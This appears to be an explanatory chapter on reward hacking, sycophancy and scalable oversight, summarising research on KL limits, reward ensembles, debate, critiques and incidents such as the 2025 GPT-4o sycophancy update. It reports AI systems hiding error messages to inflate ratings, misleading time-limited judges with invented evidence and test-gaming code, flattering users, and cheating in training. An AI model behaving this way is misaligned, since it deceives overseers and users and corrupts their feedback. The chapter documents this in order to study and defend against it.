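The danger of optimising a measure depends partly on how rare its largest errors are. If the errors follow a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, large errors become rarer at least exponentially as their size increases. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, they become rarer more slowly, so enormous errors are unusual but still matter.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. Then one answer in a million is overrated by more than 100 points. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time gains about 1.5 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.08. One answer in a trillion is overrated by more than 10,000 points, and a policy that gives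 those answers 0.01 percent of the time gains the same 1.5 points at a divergence of 0.002.

A policy can therefore gain any amount of reward by favouring ever rarer and more overrated answers, while staying close to its starting point. Nearly all its answers stay the same, and their average true quality is no better than before.

This cannot happen when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is e^−t, the same two shifts each gain about 1 point, at divergences of 0.94 and 1.00, so seeking out rarer errors does not reduce the divergence needed. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

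They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Most sampled scores followed a roughly normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of 13, and this would raise the average reward by only 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out a few extreme errors.

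If reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on an answer's true quality. For example, suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes large random errors only on answers within 1 point of average. The highest scores then go almost entirely to those mediocre answers. However strict the selection, the average quality of the selected answers will not end up above 1, even though much better answers exist.

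How selective to be when using a measure also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers someone who keeps only the highest-scoring candidates. When errors are heavy-tailed, a high overall correlation between score and goal gives little protection. The paper's rule of thumb is to keep about the top half when the correlation is 0.9 and at least the top 14 percent when it is 0.99. Picking the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.99, the score would remain informative even among the top one in 50 billion.

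These calculations assume that errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In their first case, the goal and the error are both normally distributed and may be correlated, and the goal varies more than the error. As selection becomes stricter, the score stops distinguishing among the remaining candidates, but the average value of the goal keeps rising, a result they call benign.

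In their other case, the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors tend to fall on the worst candidates. Selecting strictly on the score then drives the goal to its minimum. The goal's average falls from 1 to about 0.0001 at a score threshold of 100. With a somewhat lighter tail, it falls even further, to about 0.000001, because a very large error is then an even stronger sign of a bad candidate. Knowing how heavy the tail is therefore is not enough to predict how harmful optimisation will be.

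Developers can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would not learn to avoid ruinous losses if its reward ignored profits and losses beyond some size.

### When to stop training

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that guarantees the true reward will not fall. The rule depends on how training changes a policy's visit counts (how often it takes each action in each state). At first, training can change these counts in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. Eventually the probability of some action reaches zero and can fall no further, so training has to change direction. The proxy then rises more slowly for the same amount of change, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

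The rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. An angle of 0 means that they rank all policies identically. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. This threshold is half the maximum rate when θ is 30 degrees and about a tenth when θ is 6 degrees.

If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most θ, no optimisation step before the stopping point can lower the true reward. This guarantee no longer holds if the angle is larger.

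In a large set of small simulated tasks, training without the rule eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 percent of runs. The rule prevented all of these declines, but it also lost on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the kind and size of task. This is because it has to stop training as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even though the actual one would usually have kept rising. That loss may be acceptable where a decline would be dangerous, but developers would first need a trustworthy estimate of θ, for instance from expert judgements.

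### Limits on what a policy can favour

Early stopping limits how long training runs. Developers can also limit how strongly the final policy favours particular answers, and the kind of limit they choose has a large effect on rare, harmful answers.

*Correlated Proxies* recommends replacing KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, and comparing how often policies reach each situation as well as which actions they take. The χ² divergence is

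χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

Because χ² divides by π₀(y), it becomes very large when the new policy favours an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. Raising a one-in-a-million answer to 1 percent produces a KL divergence of 0.08 but a χ² divergence of about 100. Limiting χ² also limits the damage from a reward model's errors. On average, the new policy's answers can be overrated by at most √χ² standard deviations more than the starting policy's were. This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, provided their variance is finite. Kwa and colleagues point out that comparing situations instead of actions does not by itself fix the weakness of KL.

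A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, applies a stricter limit. It ranks the starting policy's possible answers by proxy score and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely each answer was to begin with. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm, of whatever kind, is at most 1/q times that of the starting policy. If the starting policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions and q is 1 percent, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000 decisions.

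Best-of-n sampling has a similar property, because drawing n answers makes a given bad answer at most n times as likely to appear. The table compares limits that are each just loose enough to allow best-of-147 sampling, the peak of the earlier example.

| Limit on the policy | Largest share that a one-in-a-million answer can reach |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.0 | 34% |
| χ² divergence of 73 | 0.85% |
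| Quantiliser with q = 1/147 | 0.015% |

A KL limit that looks moderate for best-of-n would thus allow reinforcement learning to raise an answer's probability from one in a million to one in three. Training might not find a policy that does this, but the limit does not prevent it.

The quantiliser's bound limits harm but does not guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues studied a closely related rule that chooses at random among all answers above some score. If errors in the score are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality, raising the threshold eventually returns the average quality to that of the starting policy. The bound also offers little reassurance if the starting policy is itself harmful, and the risk adds up over many decisions.

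### Combining reward models

A developer can also try to make the measure itself harder to exploit, for example by averaging the scores of several reward models. An answer that fools one of them may not fool the rest. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much protection such an ensemble can give. If each of J judges has errors of variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

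σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging four judges with independent errors would cut the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's. In tests with real reward models, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8 independent ones.

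Optimisation then selects for the error that remains. If that error has variance v and a program picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any fixed offset in the scores for that prompt. For a single judge with a variance of 1 and 32 answers, the bound is 2.6 points. Using four judges that are together worth 1.5 independent ones lowers it to 2.1. The bound assumes light-tailed errors and grows with K.

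Errors that all the judges share are harder to deal with, because nobody can detect them from the scores. If every judge scores confident-sounding answers 1 point too high, the scores are the same as if those answers really were 1 point better. The developer needs outside evidence, such as known correct answers, to find the error.

Afrin and Shihab had reward models choose among 32 answers that a small language model had written to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The best single reward model picked a correct answer for 7.5 percent of the problems and the average of five for 10 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A perfect reward model would have picked a correct answer for about 37 percent. The average had a clearer benefit in overstating the quality of the chosen answers much less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked significantly better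 answers than the plain average.

They also derived a bound that doesn't require light tails and that developers could calculate from labelled answers. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

Running several reward models takes a lot of computation, and some newer methods need only one. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) propose such a method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of a group of answers to the same prompt, and less likely if it scores below. For each answer, their method calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the answer to the other side of the average. The smaller that change, the less weight the answer gets. If the change is twice as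 large as the one the method guards against, the answer gets half its normal weight.

In tests on summarisation and instruction-following, a gold reward model rated this method's answers above those of rival methods, including an ensemble, in most settings. The method protects only against small changes in one layer of the reward model, so a mistake that does not depend on that layer's fine details keeps most of its influence.

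### More feedback allows more optimisation

None of these methods tells a developer what KL budget to choose for a particular reward model. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, related the budget to the number of comparisons used in training. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true quality over the starting policy can be at most about

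σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much true quality varies among possible answers, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. When p is higher, comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others.

The smaller of K and log(pM) sets the ceiling. The comparisons could support more optimisation until K reaches log(pM), after which extra optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and may exploit the reward model's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify adding about 2.3 to the budget, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many answers. The benefit grows slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling only from 3.7σ to 5.3σ.

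Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best true quality each proxy could deliver. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact form of the curve.

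The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used a model as the judge. The rule also describes only how the budget should grow. Nobody knows p for real prompts, so developers still need to find a safe starting point by checking quality directly.

### Choosing which answers to check

Some labels are much more useful than others. A reward model or AI judge may be accurate on almost everything a language model currently writes but badly wrong about a few rare answers. If experts label a sample of typical answers, they will probably miss the rare ones, which training will later make common.

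*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, October 2026) proposed envelope sampling to find such answers in advance. The developer first works out which answers would become common after training against the uncorrected judge. Experts label a sample of these, drawn to over-represent the less likely ones. The developer then corrects the judge and trains the original model against it.

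The theorem bounds how much worse the result can be than if the developer had trained on the true reward. The bound is proportional to the corrected judge's remaining error on the kind of answers the experts labelled, multiplied by a factor measuring how poorly that sample covers the answers training might lead to. Envelope sampling minimises the worst-case value of this factor.

One test of the method used a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The AI judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. A stronger AI model stood in for physicians and labelled just eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's scoring instructions.

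When the eight notes were typical, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 percent, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. With eight notes from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0 percent and quality was 0.658, barely above the untrained model, so the main benefit here was avoiding harm.

A second test used a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, on questions where the user believed a wrong answer. Optimising against this judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1 percent to 37.7 percent. After 256 labels on typical answers, the error rate was still above 33 percent, because nearly all the labels were on correct answers. With 256 labels from the envelope, it was 2.1 percent.

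The theorem assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which developers usually cannot verify. Envelope sampling also depends on correct labels. A physician who reads a note without checking it against the conversation could easily accept an invented blood pressure reading, and the corrected judge would keep rewarding it.

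## Using human judgement as feedback

People who label a system's work can only judge what they see and have time to check. In the simplest case, a simulated hand hovered in front of the camera and only appeared to grasp an object.

The reward model correctly predicted which clips people would choose, so it did not cause the failure. Christiano and colleagues found that regularly collecting new comparisons stops an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, but people comparing new clips from the same camera would have made the same mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This worked, but the researchers could only do it once someone had noticed the trick.

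### Judges who see only part of what happened

AI assistants now browse websites and run commands in the background, so the people who rate them often see only the result. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the effects of training on such ratings. In their model, the judge sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever outcome seems better on average under that belief. In their examples, an assistant installs software and the judge reads a log.

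In this example, which uses invented numbers, an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. To the user, a success is worth 6, skipping the program 0, a failure with a visible error message −4, and a failure the user doesn't know about −6. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation then fails, the log is empty, just as it would be if the assistant had skipped the program. A judge who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that an empty log follows a failed installation values it at 0.25 × −6 = −1.5. The judge therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one, which is worth −4, although the hidden failure is worse for the user.

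A second program installs correctly nine times out of ten, and a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. The assistant can ask for a detailed log, but users dislike reading it, so a success with a detailed log is worth only 5. A failure always appears in the log and is worth −4. This judge thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never tried it, and so values an empty log at 3.

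| Assistant's choice | Value to the judge | True value |
|---|---|---|
| First program: skip | −1.5 | 0 |
| First program: install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| First program: install and hide errors | 2.25 | 0 |
| Second program: skip | 3 | 0 |
| Second program: install quietly | 2.3 | 5 |
| Second program: install with a detailed log | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Training on the judge's comparisons favours hiding errors for the first program and writing a detailed log for the second. Both are worse for the user than the best option.

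In the first failure, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the judge overestimates the work by more than before, and the policy scores higher. In the second, which they call overjustification, the judge underestimates the work by less than before, but the work itself is worse. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work. The supervisor learns more about that week, but no time is left to discuss what to do next.

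Their main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the judge sees. Take a policy that looks best but isn't, and compare it with one that is best but doesn't look it. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic:

value to the judge = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Compared with the policy that is actually best, the policy that looks best to the judge is rated higher but has a lower true value. The judge must therefore overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The argument does not assume that the system intends to deceive anyone, and it also applies to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model.

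Telling judges to be more suspicious helps only in some cases. In the first example, the AI no longer benefits from hiding errors once the judge thinks that more than two-thirds of empty logs hide a failure. In the second, no level of trust leads to the right choice, because a quiet installation can never look better to the judge than skipping the program. Both usually leave an empty log, and only the installation can produce an error.

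Lang and colleagues also tried telling the training algorithm what the judge could see and believed. In four small simulations where ordinary training chose a bad policy, this method found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant hid errors, so no number of comparisons can show that the user minds the hiding. The method also needs a correct description of the judge's beliefs. Small errors in that description do little harm when the comparisons are enough to determine the goal, but nobody has such a description for real people judging complicated work. Other possible remedies are to have people make some judgements after seeing everything that happened, or to find a reliable way of asking the system what it did.

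### Judges with a few minutes to decide

A judge who has all the evidence may still lack the time to go through it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem.

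The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training on feedback.

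For the reading task, the researchers trained one model using a reward model made for that task and another using a general reward model built from public votes comparing chatbots. For programming, they first watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
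|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges were not putting in less effort.

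The outputs had changed in ways that made the judges' usual checks less reliable. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. Its programs became harder to read, so judges relied on running tests. Each judge wrote three to five, and incorrect programs often passed them all. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

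As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models using the true correctness of their answers as feedback. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed the result. In the reading task, the reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. The training also cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88 percent as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they reran the training, the trained model gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

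They then repeated the general version of the reading task with full passages, a newer model that could handle them, and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or retest the other two settings. The flaw was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. They agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original study greatly overstates how strong the effect is in normal training.

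The trained model misled the original judges even though they had the passages. But that model could not earn more reward by being right, so training could only make it more persuasive. When a model could produce the correct answer and the reward model could recognise it, training on much the same kind of feedback improved accuracy. Developers should worry most about tasks that are too hard for the model to do well and too long for the judge to check.

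### Sycophancy in preference data

Human approval can also favour answers that agree with the person asking. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this tendency in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked if the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 by up to 27 percentage points.

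To find out whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user. A simple statistical model used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

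Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

Optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into near certainty in the policy's answers. Suppose two answers are otherwise equally good and 56 percent of raters choose the one that agrees with the user. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that answer gets a reward 0.24 higher. A policy trained with no limit on drift will always give the agreeable answer. With a KL penalty weighted at 0.1, a policy that began by giving each answer half the time will give the agreeable one 92 percent of the time.

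Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreement and truth conflict, using 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes came from being unable to tell which answer was right rather than from flattery.

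More optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but reinforcement learning increased some kinds. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so human preferences are only part of the cause.

Newer measurements support a mixed explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with later training did so. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes imitating written examples as well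 as learning from preferences, so this result does not single out preferences as the cause.

Sycophancy may not be a single habit. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three suspected kinds in 948 situations where a user put pressure on a model. A program that read only the text of the answers identified the kind correctly only 57.8 percent of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from the 14th layer on. A developer who trains away one kind might therefore leave the others in place and have trouble seeing this in the answers.

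Comparing sycophancy figures from different studies is also risky. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature. They object that none of this research examines whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

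OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in unusual detail. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

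The update then passed most of its checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were not looking for sycophancy and were more concerned about tone. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' concerns and released the model.

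The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it gives better advice. Only the testers noticed the problem, and they had no formal power to stop the release.

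OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. Chandna and colleagues point out that this case involved user ratings, which differ from those of paid annotators. A user who rates an answer about their own plans or quarrels has a personal stake in what it says.

### The goblin habit

A reward can also amplify a preference that nobody knew was there. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose the chatbot's personality. One personality, Nerdy, was supposed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of the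 mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words. It was meant to reward playful writing, not mentions of creatures, but a goblin metaphor was an easy way to be playful.

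The habit then spread to answers where the reward did not apply. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also reuses answers from one round of training as examples for the next, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to instruct its coding tool not to mention them.

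Mentions of goblins are easy to count and do little harm. The same process could amplify a habit that wouldn't look wrong to a rater in any single answer, such as sounding slightly too confident.

Corrections from human feedback do not always spread as readily as bad behaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat in training also became deceptive in other ways. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

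### Written critiques

If judges miss errors because they lack time or knowledge, another model could point them out. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people without them. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that contained deliberately misleading errors.

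OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise programs, partly by having people insert bugs and describe them. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code.

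The main objection is that critiques need checking too. McAleese's critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and a hurried judge may believe a confident false criticism as easily as a confident false answer. But people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and made fewer false reports. Saunders and colleagues also found another problem, as their measurements suggested that even large models may recognise a flaw without mentioning it in a critique.

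Wen and colleagues add that most research on assisting judges, apart from Saunders's, has not tested that assistance on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds ordinary bugs might do much worse on code from a model that has learned in training to get past reviewers.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges which one wins. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them alone.

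The theoretical claim for debate is that it lets a judge settle questions far too large to check directly. Suppose a claim depends on ten smaller claims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on for six levels, down to a million simple facts. The judge could never check them all. But if the claim is false, at least one of the ten claims below it must be false, and the honest debater can point to it. The other debater then has to defend that claim, and the honest one points to a false claim below it. After six exchanges, the argument comes down to one fact that the judge can check.

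Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this precise. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in NP, where each correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains all problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long they take. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

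Experiments usually create a weak judge by withholding information from it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues let two models argue about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from it, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

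Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on judgements from the debate project. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges had several aids for telling whether an argument was correct, none of which the reward model had. Unlike Khan's persuasive debaters, Wen's model faced no opponent and no check on its quotations, and it learned to persuade people of wrong answers.

Debate also worked better than a single adviser in a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which people did the arguing. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing one expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But the benefit depends heavily on whether the debaters can quote information that the judge lacks. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested language models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics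 and coding. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every type of task. Compared with answering alone, debate helped them on reading tasks where they couldn't see the text and gave mixed results elsewhere.

The theory also assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that this assumption often failed when people played the debaters. A dishonest debater can build an argument with a thousand steps and a mistake in one of them. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong, and someone who guesses will almost always pick a sound one. The judge then can't tell the false argument from a long, correct one.

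In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate to address this problem. One system breaks a claim into parts, and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest system can win even if no one locates the flaw, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those estimates. It is unclear how many real arguments meet that condition.

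Oversight also becomes less reliable when the overseer is much less capable than the system it oversees. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play several games between an overseer and a system it was meant to control. They estimated that, with a gap of 400 Elo points, oversight would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debate and about 10 percent of the time when the task was to find a back door hidden in code.

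### Dividing the work

Raters can also check a large task in pieces. OpenAI tried this in 2021 with summaries of whole books, which take a rater many hours to check. A model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Raters judged one small step at a time. The best model's summaries matched the average quality of human ones only about 5 percent of the time. Many read like a list of events, because raters who saw only a single passage could not tell what mattered to the book as a whole.

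Better evidence comes from a separate 2024 programming study, in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to split a long program into parts that people could easily understand and repair. Over 177 hours of trials, non-experts with this help solved 33.3 percent more problems and worked 3.3 times as fast, which brought them level with unassisted experts.

Splitting a review into parts works when the parts can be judged separately. Some faults appear only when the parts are considered together, as when two functions are each correct but make different assumptions about the same data. If the system under review decides how to divide its own work, it can also leave a fault where no reviewer is assigned to look.

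### Rewarding steps

A related method gives feedback on each step of the reasoning, not just on the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on single steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. A solution with ten steps, each rated 98 percent likely to be correct, scores 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 20 percent, the score falls to 0.17, even if the final answer is right.

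The researchers used this model to choose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. They did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions.

Feedback on each step improves a model's reasoning more than its final answers. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on steps and feedback on results led to similar error rates in final answers to school mathematics problems. Getting the reasoning right as well required either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct final answers, their best methods cut the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

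In its January 2025 report on the model R1, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave three reasons for no longer rewarding individual reasoning steps. Steps are hard to define outside mathematics, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, and a model trained to judge steps becomes another proxy for the system to exploit. R1 instead learned mainly from checks on its final answers.

Rewarding steps may also stop a system from setting up a trick early and benefiting from it later. *MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rewards each step according to whether an overseer thinks it is a good idea at the time, and gives the step no credit for what happens afterwards. In one test, a model wrote its own software tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training encouraged it to write easy tests. Under MONA, the program's later success added nothing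 to the reward for writing an easy test, so the model had no incentive to write one. However, the system can't discover good plans whose value the overseer fails to foresee.

### Judging research

Research proposals are especially hard to judge because it may take years to learn whether an idea was good. AI systems now do some AI safety research, and someone has to decide which of their ideas deserve time and money.

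*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well models generate research ideas. Six models read the literature in four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers published in 2026. The models found the topics and general methods that people went on to use, but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from a model, and the models' proposals fell furthest below the human papers on likelihood of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models had not found good directions that people had missed.

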